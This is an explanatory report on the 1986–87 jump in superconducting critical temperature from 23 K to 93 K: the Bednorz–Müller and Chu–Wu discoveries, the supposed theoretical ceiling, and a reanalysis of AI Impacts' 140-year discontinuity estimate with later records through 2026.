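# High-temperature superconductors (1986–87) as a discontinuity in a scientific trend

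## How did the record temperature for superconductivity jump from 23 K to 93 K?

High-temperature superconductors are ceramics that carry electric current with no resistance at much higher temperatures than metals and alloys can. Physicists found the first one in January 1986. A year later, the record temperature for superconductivity had risen from 23 K to 93 K. It had risen only 19 K in the 75 years before 1986.

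People who study AI discuss this episode because they want to know how often a technology advances far beyond its past trend, and so how seriously to take the possibility that AI will. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines a "discontinuity" as an advance that would have taken at least ten years longer at the previous rate than it did. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts the 1987 record among ten large and clear cases, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts its size at 140 years.

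### The records from 1911 to 1993

An ordinary wire resists electric current and turns some of its energy into heat. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about 4 kelvin (K), or 4 Celsius degrees above absolute zero (−273 °C), and found that its resistance had vanished. A material that loses its resistance this way is called a superconductor, and the temperature below which it does so is its critical temperature, or Tc. Superconductors also push magnetic fields out of their interior, an effect called the Meissner effect. Resistance can fall for other reasons, so a convincing claim of superconductivity needs the magnetic evidence as well.

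The most important temperature in practice was 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. Every superconductor known before 1986 needed liquid helium in practical use. Helium boils at 4.2 K, is rare and expensive, and boils away quickly when it absorbs even a little heat. Muller and Bednorz (1987), in *High-temperature superconductivity*, note that cheaper coolants such as nitrogen absorb up to 100 times as much heat as helium does when they evaporate. A superconductor that worked in liquid nitrogen might therefore make lossless power lines affordable, if it could also carry a large current.

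The main records at ambient pressure, meaning normal atmospheric pressure, run as follows.

| Year | Material | Tc |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.15 K |
| about 1930 | Niobium | 9.3 K |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride (NbN) | 16 K |
| 1973 | Niobium–germanium (Nb3Ge) | 23.2 K |
| 1986 | Lanthanum barium copper oxide (LBCO) | 35 K |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) | 93 K |
| 1988 | Bismuth cuprate | about 105 K |
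| 1988 | Thallium cuprate | about 125 K |
| 1993 | Mercury cuprate (Hg-1223) | about 133 K |

Every material in this table from 1986 onward is a cuprate, a ceramic built around layers of copper and oxygen. AI Impacts dates the bismuth compound to 1987, but *The Tc to Beat is 125 K* (Physics Today, 1988) dates the reports of new oxides to January 1988 onward. The 1993 record stood for more than three decades. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues raised it to 151 K by squeezing the same mercury compound and suddenly releasing the pressure at 4.2 K (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, 2026).

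Before 1986 the record temperature for superconductivity rose slowly and at a fairly steady rate. Muller and Bednorz extended the 1911–1973 trend forward and found that it would have reached 30 K in 1990.

### The expected ceiling near 30 K

John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in 1957 with what is now called BCS theory. An electron moving through a crystal pulls the nearby positive ions slightly toward itself. The ions are heavy and return slowly, so a slight excess of positive charge remains after the electron has passed. This charge attracts a second electron, and the two form a pair. All the pairs settle into one shared quantum state. An impurity cannot deflect a single electron without breaking up a pair, which takes energy, so the current flows without resistance. Heat supplies that energy, and at Tc the last pairs break up.

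Chu, Deng and Lv (2015), in *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*, give the theory's formula for the critical temperature:

Tc = 1.14 × Θ × exp(−1/NV)

Here Θ (the Debye temperature) reflects how fast the crystal can vibrate, N is the density of electron states available for pairing, and V is the strength of the attraction. With Θ at 300 K, raising NV from 0.3 to 0.4 raises Tc from about 12 K to about 28 K. The formula has no maximum, so the expected ceiling came from further arguments about how far the three quantities can rise together. A stiff crystal vibrates fast but tends to have a weak V, as Chu and colleagues explain, and too high an N or V can make the crystal change structure or even collapse.

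In 1968 William McMillan extended the formula to stronger attraction and estimated a maximum of 30 to 40 K. According to *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*, that estimate came from the properties of the materials he had examined, not from any general requirement of stability. Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson took a more abstract approach in 1972. *Two Bounds on the Maximum Phonon-Mediated Superconducting Transition Temperature*, in which Jonathan Moussa and Cohen later reviewed that work, describes three arguments that led to different limits. One assumed that a stable material must screen electric charge in a particular way, and it gave a limit of about 10 K. Known alloys had already passed 20 K, so this could not be a strict law. Cohen and Anderson acknowledged that variations in the electric field on the scale of single atoms could loosen the limit. They expected most materials with strong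 variations of this kind to become insulators, but they did not rule out exceptions.

The Soviet physicist Vitaly Ginzburg and his associates also openly disputed the Cohen–Anderson derivation from first principles. Sadovskii's *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025) records that Cohen eventually accepted the counter-arguments but Anderson never did. In 1973 Bardeen, one of the three physicists who developed BCS theory, proposed with David Allender and James Bray that layers of metal and semiconductor might superconduct at high temperatures, with electronic excitations rather than vibrations binding the electron pairs.

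Even so, most physicists had come to expect a limit. Sadovskii describes a common belief by 1986 that pairing through vibrations could not raise Tc above 30 or 40 K. This belief probably rested as much on the fact that nobody had beaten 23 K since 1973 as on theory. It is therefore too strong to say that BCS theory ruled out the jump to 93 K, or, as AI Impacts does, that theory "apparently predicted" an upper limit of 30 K. Boeri's *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019) gives what seems the fairest reading. Within one class of materials, a stronger attraction also softens the vibrations, so Tc peaks before the crystal becomes unstable. The peak is at about 25 K for the niobium alloys that held the records, and higher for classes with stiffer bonds, such as magnesium diboride.

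### Bednorz and Müller turn to oxides

K. Alex Müller and J. Georg Bednorz worked at IBM's research laboratory in Rüschlikon, near Zurich, where physicists had studied insulating oxides for more than two decades. Neither belonged to the groups trying to improve the alloys. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) present this as an advantage, because an outsider looking at the chart of records would conclude that the alloys could not be improved further.

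A few oxides were already known to superconduct, including a lithium titanium oxide from 1973 and a barium lead bismuth oxide from 1975, both at 13 K. This was well below the record of 23 K, but these two oxides have few mobile electrons and a small N, so by the BCS formula their V had to be unusually large. Bednorz and Müller looked for oxides in which V might be larger still. They settled on compounds with nickel or copper ions that show the Jahn–Teller effect, in which the cage of oxygen atoms around an ion distorts spontaneously, which lowers the energy of the ion's electrons. An electron that drags such a distortion along as it moves interacts very strongly with the crystal. Bednorz and Müller were thus reasoning from BCS theory, but physicists still have no accepted theory of what binds the pairs in cuprates, so it is unclear whether that reasoning was correct.

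Bednorz and Müller began in 1983 with lanthanum nickel oxide, which conducts like a metal. They replaced some of the nickel with aluminium, hoping to slow the electrons enough for the distortions to take hold, but the metal gradually turned into a semiconductor. They replaced lanthanum with the smaller yttrium atom to strain the crystal, and got much the same result. They also made a series with copper replacing some of the nickel, which stayed metallic down to 4 K but did not superconduct. By 1985 they had begun to wonder whether the superconductor they were looking for existed. Bednorz thought the project survived that year mainly because he gained daytime use of an automatic measuring system, after long working evenings on another group's equipment.

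In late 1985 Bednorz came across an article by three French scientists, Claude Michel, L. Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau. They were interested in catalysts and had made an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper that conducted like a metal. The oxide contained copper in two charge states, which was what Bednorz and Müller wanted. The French group had reported measurements only down to −100 °C, far too warm to reveal superconductivity.

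Bednorz made his own samples within a day but did not measure them until after a visit by IBM's director of research and a long vacation. When he cooled one in mid-January 1986, its resistance first fell, then rose as the temperature dropped further, and then fell by half at 11 K. Over the next two weeks, he and Müller varied the composition and the heat treatment and raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K. Their chart of record temperatures dates the discovery to 27 January 1986.

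Luck played a part. Bednorz's wet-chemical method had failed to reproduce the French compound cleanly, so the samples were mixtures. The French compound turned out not to superconduct, and the superconductivity came from a different, layered compound in the mixture, now known as LBCO. *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, an April 1987 report in Physics Today, adds that the French recipe of heating the ingredients in air at 1000 °C does not produce the layered compound.

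Physicists had seen many claims of high-temperature superconductivity that nobody could repeat, and Bednorz and Müller were careful. They found that a larger measuring current pushed the resistance drop to lower temperatures, as it would in a superconductor made of loosely connected grains. They did not yet have the instrument for the magnetic test, so they called their paper "Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba-La-Cu-O System". *Zeitschrift für Physik* received it on 17 April. Their caution was reasonable, because 35 K was only the temperature at which the resistance began to drop. *The Prizes of High T* (Europhysics News, 1988) points out that the resistance of those first samples reached zero only at around 10 K.

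The new magnetometer was ready in September 1986, and it showed the Meissner effect. Audiences were still sceptical when Bednorz and Müller began to give talks. At the end of November, the two men learned from a Japanese newspaper that Shoji Tanaka's group at the University of Tokyo had successfully repeated the experiment.

### Chu and Wu replace lanthanum with yttrium

Paul Chu of the University of Houston had kept working on oxide superconductors through years of little progress. In *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston* (2017), Chu recalls reading the Zurich paper on 8 November 1986 and reproducing its result by Thanksgiving. On 4 December he showed the data at a meeting in Boston, where Koichi Kitazawa of the Tokyo group announced that they had magnetic evidence as well. On 10 December Chu told Müller by telephone that he was confident of reaching 77 K. Müller admitted some months later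 that he had thought this too optimistic.

Chu gave little weight to the argument that structural instability would stop progress at 30 K, because his group's earlier experiments on the niobium family of alloys had found that such instabilities changed Tc by a few tenths of a degree at most. His group now put the new oxide under pressure. *Recent Studies in Superconductivity at Extreme Pressures* (2007) gives an early result, a rise in Tc from 32 K to 40 K under 1.4 gigapascals (roughly 14,000 times atmospheric pressure). In the last week of December the group reported the start of superconductivity at 52 K, well past the supposed limit, at a similar pressure. Tc was rising with pressure more than ten times as fast as it did in the alloys.

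Chu reasoned that if squeezing the crystal from outside raised its transition temperature, smaller atoms might do the same by squeezing it from within. He could replace the barium with strontium or calcium, or the lanthanum with yttrium or lutetium. Before the end of 1986, groups in Tokyo, in Beijing and at AT&T Bell Laboratories had used strontium to reach about 40 K at ambient pressure. Calcium lowered the transition temperature.

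The Houston group had also seen signs of superconductivity at higher temperatures but could not reproduce them reliably. From 25 November, the resistance of some mixed samples occasionally dropped sharply near 70 K. Chu showed these data in Boston to Maw-Kuen Wu, a former student then at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, and persuaded him to join the search. On 12 January 1987, one Houston sample gave a magnetic signal of superconductivity up to about 96 K, but by the next day the sample had degraded and the signal was gone. Chu also filed a patent application on 12 January that happened to include the formula of an yttrium compound that Houston tried but failed to make.

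Wu and two graduate students, Jim Ashburn and C. J. Torng, succeeded with it in Huntsville. Riordon's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* dates their measurement to 27 January 1987, exactly one year after the date on Bednorz and Müller's chart. The critical temperature was so far above the usual range that their equipment was poorly suited to measuring it. To check the result, they replaced the liquid helium in the apparatus with liquid nitrogen, and the sample still superconducted. They made a second batch in case an impurity had caused the effect, got the same result, and flew to Houston for better measurements, which put the critical temperature at about 93 K.

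Chu's reasoning led him to the right element, but the explanation behind it has not held up. Yttrium produced YBCO, a new compound with chains of copper atoms as well as layers, rather than a compressed version of LBCO with the same crystal structure. *Ion-size effects on cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (2013) reports that smaller atoms lower the maximum Tc of cuprates, while outside pressure raises it, and describes this contrast as an unsolved puzzle. The pressure experiments seem to have guided Chu and Wu to yttrium without predicting the compound they would find.

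### The rush of early 1987

The US National Science Foundation announced the result on 16 February. On the advice of a patent attorney, Chu's team withheld the composition until their papers appeared in *Physical Review Letters* on 2 March. But the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* had already reported, on 25 February, superconductivity at up to 100 K in an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper.

That news led researchers at Bell Communications Research to re-examine five samples containing yttrium and barium, which they had prepared on 3 January, more than three weeks before the Huntsville measurement. X-rays had shown that the samples were mixtures, and magnetic tests had suggested that they were probably not superconducting. When the researchers measured the samples' resistance, two of the five superconducted at 91 K. Other laboratories isolated the active compound, YBa2Cu3O7, within days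 of starting work on it. They soon found that most rare-earth elements could replace yttrium and still give a Tc above 90 K.

The printed programme for the American Physical Society's annual March meeting in New York listed 3,080 abstracts, only one of which concerned the Zurich compound. The organisers added an evening session on 18 March, which grew to 51 short talks. More than a thousand physicists waited outside the ballroom at the New York Hilton and filled its 1,140 seats within minutes. Several hundred more stood in the aisles, and others watched on monitors in the lobbies. The session closed at 3:15 a.m. Michael Schluter of Bell Laboratories called it "a Woodstock for physics", and it became known by that name.

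In *On The Crest Of A Superconductivity Tsunami*, Pendlebury (1988) counted several hundred publications on superconductivity in the early months of 1987, and Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October. Some physicists expected the record temperature to keep rising at the same pace. Several groups had seen sharp drops in resistance near 240 K in mixed samples, much like the early signs of YBCO, and Chu told Physics Today that with the same luck 240 K might come "in the near future". Nobody managed to turn those results into a stable superconductor, and six years later the record at ambient pressure was 133 K.

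## How did AI Impacts get 140 years, and does the figure hold up?

AI Impacts reached 140 years by comparing the jump to 93 K with the average pace of the previous 75 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on whether one expects the record to rise by a fixed number of degrees each year or by a fixed percentage. AI Impacts also claims that the jump began a period of faster progress, at 5.7 K a year, but the records at ambient pressure fit that claim badly.

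### The method

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the project measured discontinuities in years. A researcher calculates the average rate of progress between the first record and the last one before the new step, divides the size of the step by that rate, and subtracts the years that passed since the last record. In the worked example, a measure stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development took it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a century of standstill followed by a sudden return to the old trend does not count as a discontinuity.

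The researcher also has to choose the shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts considers only straight lines and exponential curves unless the data very clearly follow something else. It treats a trend that does not bend upward as linear, and leans toward exponential in ambiguous cases.

Discontinuities of over ten years are common in sparse or noisy data, where any extrapolation is a guess. A researcher therefore judged by eye, without a statistical test, whether each one departed clearly from an established trend. AI Impacts calls those that did "robust".

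AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, and says its cases are probably heavily skewed toward large discontinuities. Its method therefore gives an estimate of how big the superconductor jump was, but not of how often jumps that big happen.

### The calculation for YBCO

The trend starts with mercury at 4.15 K and ends with LBCO at 35 K in 1986, 75.2 years later by the project's dates. The calculation for YBCO then runs:

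(35 − 4.15) K ÷ 75.2 years = 0.41 K a year

(93 − 35) K ÷ 0.41 K a year = 141 years

141 years − 1 year = 140 years

AI Impacts took the data from a chart in the University of Cambridge's online teaching materials and checked most of it against other sources. AI Impacts' date for mercury is about five months too early, which changes the 140-year figure by less than a year.

The same method gives three other discontinuities.

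| Year | Material | Step | Earlier rate | Discontinuity | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 9.3 K to 16 K | 0.27 K a year | 14 years | No: short, unclear trend |
| 1986 | LBCO | 23.2 K to 35 K | 0.30 K a year | 26 years | No: uneven trend |
| 1987 | YBCO | 35 K to 93 K | 0.41 K a year | 140 years | Yes |
| 1987 or 1988 | Bismuth cuprate | 93 K to 105 K | 1.17 K a year | 10 years | No: came just after a big jump |

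LBCO, the discovery that won the Nobel Prize, was a much smaller discontinuity than YBCO. Its 12 K step was worth 39 years of progress, but nearly 13 years had passed since the previous record. Grace considered LBCO surprising mostly for theoretical reasons, rather than because it was far above the temperature trend.

The bismuth compound barely qualifies, if it does at all. The project's figures imply a date in the middle of 1987, which gives 9.7 years, rounded to 10. If the discovery dates from January 1988, as Physics Today's account suggests, the result is 9.3 years, below the threshold. AI Impacts also has a rule that researchers should generally recognise a new, faster trend after two discontinuities in a row. LBCO and YBCO were two in a row, and a further 12 K would not be a discontinuity against the pace they set.

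AI Impacts also uses the name "YBCO superconductors" for the cuprates as a whole. The slip does not affect the numbers.

### How much does the answer depend on the assumptions?

The figure depends most on whether the trend is modeled as a straight line or an exponential curve. From 1911 to 1986 the record rose by an average of 2.9% a year. At that rate, going from 35 K to 93 K takes about 34 years, so YBCO was only about 33 years ahead of the trend. LBCO was about 2 years ahead.

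The headline figure of 140 years assumes a purely linear trend. AI Impacts also gave an exponential trend a weight of 35% for YBCO, which produces a blended figure of 103 years, or 85 years with a geometric mean. These two figures fall on either side of the 100-year threshold for a "large" discontinuity, so it is unclear whether YBCO passes it.

The next table also varies the other assumptions. The 140 years in the first row is AI Impacts' published result. The other figures are new calculations that apply its method to the records.

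| Assumption | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' data and dates | 140 years | 33 years |
| Earlier rate taken from 1911–1973 only, without LBCO | 189 years | 34 years |
| Strontium compound at about 40 K (late 1986) counted as a record | 112 years | 28 years |
| LBCO at 52 K under pressure (December 1986) counted as a record | 65 years | 17 years |
| LBCO and YBCO treated as one event, measured from 1973 | 215 years | 37 years |

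The linear reading seems better. Until 1941 the record rose by about 0.39 K a year, or 4.6%. From 1941 to 1973 it rose by about 0.22 K a year, or 1.2%. Both rates fell, but the percentage rate fell by about three quarters and the rate in degrees by less than half. Müller and Bednorz also seem to have assumed a roughly straight line when they projected that the old trend would reach 30 K in 1990. A straight line through the first and last points gives 28 K for that year, and an exponential curve gives 37 K. However, YBCO was only the eighth record in the series, which leaves too few points to determine the curve's shape.

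The middle rows show another weakness of the method. It scores each record separately, so a burst of progress scores lower if researchers published an intermediate result. AI Impacts left out the strontium compound that reached about 40 K a few weeks before YBCO. Grace noticed a material in between on another chart and thought it unlikely to change the conclusion. The conclusion does hold with the strontium compound included, though the jump then only narrowly exceeds 100 years. It fails if high-pressure results count, because Chu's group had by then reached 52 K by compressing LBCO.

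Treating LBCO and YBCO as one event avoids this problem. It also fits the history better, since Chu and Wu were trying to improve on LBCO when they found YBCO. The linear figure then rises to 215 years.

It seems safe to conclude that the 1987 record was well ahead of any reasonable extrapolation, because every version in the table gives a jump of more than ten years. It also seems more likely than not that the jump counts as "large", since four of the five linear versions give more than a hundred years and the linear reading fits better. The exact figure of 140 years deserves little weight. Grace expected many details of the project to change with more work, but would have been surprised if the list of robust discontinuities gained or lost more than three entries. Nothing here is a reason to remove YBCO from that list.

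### Did progress move to a new rate?

AI Impacts reports that YBCO coincided with an increase in the rate of progress from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year. Grace calls it a striking case of a technology that brings "a new rate of progress" more than a single jump. If that were right, the faster progress after YBCO would matter more than the jump itself.

The source of the 5.7 K a year figure is unclear, but it probably combines ambient-pressure records with a high-pressure one. AI Impacts shows a chart that runs to 2015 and includes a compound of hydrogen and sulphur that superconducts at 203 K under very high pressure. Going from 35 K in 1986 to 203 K in 29.5 years works out at 5.7 K a year. The ambient-pressure record alone rose from 35 K in 1986 to 133 K in 1993, or about 13 K a year, and the two kinds of record have had very different histories since then.

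If the ambient-pressure record had risen by 5.7 K a year from 133 K in 1993, it would have reached about 321 K, or 48 °C, in 2026. Instead, it stayed at 133 K until March 2026, when Deng and colleagues reported 151 K. That is an average of about 0.55 K a year over 33 years, much closer to the old rate than to the supposed new one. The 2026 record is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' method either, because the 18 K rise took 33 years and would have taken between 11 and 12 at the average rate from 1911 to 1993.

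The new record also differs in kind from the old one, because it depends on first putting the crystal under pressure. The mercury cuprate Hg-1223 superconducts at 133 K at atmospheric pressure and at higher temperatures under pressure. Deng, Chu and their colleagues in Houston tried to keep the higher superconducting temperature after removing the pressure, using a method they call pressure quenching. They squeezed a crystal about a tenth of a millimetre across between two diamonds, cooled it to 4.2 K and quickly released the pressure. In the best run, the crystal began to superconduct at 158 K under 18.9 gigapascals (GPa), nearly 190,000 times atmospheric pressure, and at 151 K after the release.

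The cold seems to be essential, because releasing the pressure at 77 K preserved a transition temperature of only 139 K. X-ray diffraction showed the same crystal structure afterwards, but the lines were broader, which is a sign of strain or defects. Deng and colleagues think these defects hold the crystal in its high-pressure state.

The state is not permanent. One crystal held at 77 K kept its Tc of 149 K, with a slight decrease, for at least three days. Heating above 200 K degrades the effect, and warming another crystal to room temperature lowered its Tc from 147 K to 143 K. The 151 K figure is the temperature at which resistance started to fall, measured inside the diamond cell. When the group took a crystal out of the cell for a magnetic test, about 78% of its volume superconducted, but only below about 140 K. The group also saw signs of superconductivity at 172 K in a single run, but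 has not managed to reproduce them.

Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, reports that the electrical leads tended to break when the pressure was released and that the tiny samples were hard to recover. Pressure quenching is for now a laboratory technique, and 133 K remains the record for a cuprate that doesn't need it.

No confirmed ambient-pressure record appears to have followed by early December 2026. In August, Bondarenko, Prokhorov and colleagues (2026) reported superconductivity at 295 K and normal pressure in hydrogen-treated iron selenide (*High-Temperature Superconductivity of the Fe-Se-H compound*). Their evidence is how a powdered sample absorbed microwaves in a magnetic field, which falls well short of showing zero resistance and the Meissner effect. Nobody seems to have confirmed the result.

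**High pressure.** Here the record did keep rising.

| Year | Material | Tc | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Mercury cuprate (Hg-1223) | 164 K | 31 GPa |
| 2015 | Hydrogen sulphide (H3S) | 203 K | about 150 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride (LaH10) | 250–260 K | 180–190 GPa |
| 2025 | Lanthanum scandium hydride (LaSc2H24) | 298 K | 260 GPa |

The last three materials are hydrides, compounds rich in hydrogen. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so its atoms vibrate very fast, which raises Θ in the BCS formula. Physicists regard the hydrides as conventional superconductors, in which vibrations bind the electron pairs. If they are right, the hydrides disprove the old belief that this mechanism could not work above 30 or 40 K. The cuprates were not clear evidence against that belief because their mechanism is disputed.

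Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported the 298 K result in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*. Computer calculations had predicted the compound and its structure, and the group made it by using a laser to heat a metal alloy and a hydrogen-rich material under pressure. Resistance dropped sharply at 283 to 298 K in four separate cells and reached zero in two of them. A strong magnetic field lowered the transition temperature by about 11 K, as it should in a superconductor. But the samples were 0.01 to 0.02 mm across, too small to test for the Meissner effect, so Dumé (2025), in *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures*, presented the result as the researchers' claim.

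There is more magnetic evidence for the earlier hydrides, though physicists still argue about how to interpret some of it. *Generalized Critical-State Analysis of Local Field Screening in High-Pressure Yttrium Polyhydride* (2026) cites images of magnetic screening in lanthanum hydride and describes a dispute over H3S, in which Jorge Hirsch and Frank Marsiglio argued that the measured screening was not evidence of a true Meissner effect. *Direct Validation of Superconductivity through Contact-Free Detection of Persistent Supercurrents* (2026) lists two papers that *Nature* retracted, a 2020 paper on room-temperature superconductivity and a 2023 paper on superconductivity at near-ambient conditions.

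Pressure has also raised the Tc of cuprates. In August 2026, Mark, Do and colleagues reported in *Evidence for superconductivity at 190 K in a pressure-overdoped cuprate* that a bismuth cuprate with a Tc of 109 K at ambient pressure reached 190 K at 60 GPa. The rise appeared only when the material around the sample transmitted the pressure fairly evenly. The 190 K figure is the highest for any cuprate, but well below those for the hydrides.

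If high-pressure records count, the rate of 5.7 K a year has held up. At that rate, the record would have risen from 35 K in 1986 to about 262 K in late 2025, and the reported record was 298 K. But this average combines two bursts of progress with a slower period between them, from 1994 to 2015, when the record rose only 39 K. It rose 95 K in the next ten years, after researchers had turned to a different class of materials.

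The 140 years and the new rate of 5.7 K a year also depend on different sets of records. The rate is supported only if high-pressure records are counted, but counting them brings in Chu's 52 K result from December 1986, which reduces the YBCO step to about 65 years. The ambient-pressure series seems the better choice, since AI Impacts used it to measure the jump. On that series, the record rose by about 110 K in seven years and then barely moved for three decades.

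This matters for a wider pattern AI Impacts found. Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 with at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace inferred that a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely, but had not measured this carefully and recommended checking it before relying on it.

Part of the overlap comes from the method, because when a trend speeds up abruptly, the next records run ahead of the old average and count as discontinuities. For a forecaster who has just seen a jump, the more useful figure is how many trends with a discontinuity also changed pace. Grace found discontinuities of some kind in 53% of the trends, or about 20, and roughly 14 of those changed pace. That is still a strong association, but it doesn't show how long the faster progress lasts. Someone who followed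 Grace's rule in 1987 would have correctly expected more quick gains, as the record rose another 40 K in six years, but the same expectation in 1993 would have been wrong for the next 33 years.

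## Was it a discovery that caused the jump?

Two discoveries caused the jump, and the more original one produced the smaller gain. Bednorz and Müller found a new class of superconductors in 1986 and raised the record by 12 K. Wu and Chu then found another member of that class by changing the composition, and raised the record by a further 58 K.

Here, a jump is "discovery-driven" if it came from finding a new kind of material, phenomenon or method, and "engineering-driven" if it came from building something larger, costlier or better on known principles. This division is an interpretation. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists the project's cases and totals but does not sort the cases this way, and Grace leaves open whether discontinuities come more from "insights" than from "turning known cranks of progress". NISTEP, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology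 Policy, made a similar distinction in a report on research consortia, treating work on the older superconductors as mainly an engineering challenge and work on the new ones as a scientific challenge.

### A new class and a better member of it

The project's researchers scored each event from 0 to 5 for how fundamentally new its approach was. They gave LBCO 3.5 and YBCO 2, and were less certain about YBCO. YBCO's low score seems fair as a description of the method, since swapping one element for a chemically similar one is routine. But no theory had predicted YBCO, and it was a different compound with a different structure rather than an engineering improvement on LBCO.

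Grace wondered why the least surprising cuprate came first, and guessed that there are many unremarkable cuprates, and that one becomes famous only if somebody finds it before the more exciting ones. That seems plausible. If a laboratory had made YBCO first, the record would have gone from 23 K to 93 K in one step, and nobody would now distinguish the idea from the gain in temperature.

### Why such a large gain was available

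Most discoveries do not produce a jump like this. Grace looked at a list of about 70 basic scientific advances of similar standing from the 20th century, and thought that probably far fewer of them had immediately given people a new capability. Several things made superconductivity different.

Physicists were mostly looking elsewhere, and the expected ceiling near 30 K was only part of the reason. Bernd Matthias, whom *Recent advances in iron-based superconductors toward applications* (2017) credits with discovering about 1,000 superconductors, promoted a set of empirical rules for finding new ones. The usual version recommends cubic crystals with a high density of electron states and advises avoiding oxygen, magnetism, insulators and theorists. The rules worked fairly well for the niobium alloys but were misleading for cuprates, which *Materials Design for New Superconductors* (2016) describes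 as layered, magnetic oxide insulators with added charge carriers.

It is less clear how much the rules held anyone back. Bussmann-Holder and Müller (2010), in *The route to high temperature superconductivity in transition metal oxides*, write that Matthias definitely excluded oxides. But *Room Temperature Superconductivity* (2022) describes the warning against oxygen as unwritten, and *Epilogue* (2015) reports that Matthias was quite interested in oxide superconductors for several years before his death.

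Very few people were studying the right compounds. Barth and Marx's *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors* counts articles and patents on copper oxides that contain both an alkaline earth, such as barium, and a rare earth, such as lanthanum or yttrium. Only 25 appeared before 1985, but there were about 65,000 by March 2006. Müller was at a conference in Sicily when he had the idea of searching copper oxides, according to the University of Zurich, and he and Bednorz pursued it confidentially as a "submarine project".

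Bednorz and Müller cite research on layered cuprates done in Bordeaux in 1973 and by Soviet chemists in 1979. Like the later French work, this research was aimed at catalysis. Chemists may therefore have been able to make a cuprate superconductor for a decade before anyone cooled one enough to detect its superconductivity.

The oxide superconductors already known gave physicists little reason to expect the jump. Strontium titanate superconducts at 0.3 K. Bednorz and colleagues at IBM raised this to 1.2 K by adding niobium, but could get no higher. The two better oxides, from 1973 and 1975, reached 13 K. Attempts to improve the second failed because the compound changed structure and became an insulator. A separate plot of the oxides in 1985 would have shown a record temperature unchanged for twelve years, at little more than half that of the alloys.

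Grace noticed that some jumps look less surprising on a narrower trend, because a technology can improve steadily for years before it overtakes the old record and appears as a sudden jump. The oxide record instead jumped from 13 K to 35 K and then to 93 K. Bednorz and Müller acted on a better clue than the trend, the unusually strong attraction between electrons in the 13 K oxides, but it gave no indication that 93 K was possible.

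Experiments were also cheap. Bednorz could make a new oxide in a day, and Wu's group in Huntsville consisted of Wu and two graduate students. Two people at IBM could spend more than two years on an unpopular idea without persuading a large organisation to pay for it. If each attempt had cost millions of dollars, the low opinion of oxides would probably have stopped the search.

Finally, a compound's composition and structure largely determine its critical temperature. YBCO superconducted at about 93 K almost as soon as anyone made it and measured it properly, whereas an engineer who thinks of a ship five times heavier than any other still has to build it. Barth and Marx note that purity, crystal size and microstructure also affect critical temperature, and Bednorz and Müller report that YBCO with too little oxygen superconducts at only about 55 K, but chemists could correct such faults in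 days or weeks.

### How much did the surge of effort contribute?

The growth in the number of people working on superconductors after 1986 is a poor alternative to discovery as an explanation for YBCO, because the rush came mostly after the 93 K result. The Scientist's *Early Citations Mark 1987 Nobel* (1987) reports that only one paper had cited the Zurich result by the end of 1986, and five more cited it in January and February. The number rose to 29 in March 1987, after Wu and Chu had published. By the end of March 1988, Pendlebury counted nearly 1,000 citations. Citations lag behind laboratory work, however, and groups on three continents had already started by December 1986.

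Fast replication still mattered. Chu reproduced the Zurich result within three weeks of reading about it, and the yttrium experiments would have come later if he hadn't.

The surge in research is a better explanation for the records that followed, up to 125 K in 1988. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1990 that federal funding for high-temperature superconductivity had grown from $45 million in fiscal year 1987 to about $130 million in 1990. It estimated that there were about 1,000 full-time researchers in the United States, 1,200 in Japan and 2,000 in the Soviet Union in 1989. Hopes for the technology drove much of this growth. Nowotny and Felt argue in *Reconfiguring actors and knowledge* (2009) that such hopes helped to create the field, although there was little solid evidence for them at first.

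All this effort did not keep the record rising. In June 1991 Physics Today described the field as large and active, but noted that nobody had reported an accepted Tc above 125 K for more than three years. The record rose only 8 K more before its long pause began in 1993. Barth and Marx found that publications on the rare-earth cuprates peaked around 1989 and had fallen by 70 to 80% by about 2006. Falling effort may partly explain that pause, but it can't explain the earlier stall at 125 K, when effort was near its height. It seems more likely that the new researchers quickly found most of the improvements possible with this class of materials.

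### The other nine large jumps

Few of the other large, robust discontinuities came from a discovery. The causes in this table follow Grace, who offers several only tentatively. The last column gives the project's 0-to-5 score for how fundamentally new the approach was.

| Event | What jumped | Likely main cause | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Building in stone on a colossal scale | 1 |
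| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | A land technology extended under the ocean | 5 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | One designer's ambition | 1.5 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | A better cable on the same principle | 1 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | Unusual demand, for a psychological weapon | 1 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | Aircraft reached the necessary range | 4 |
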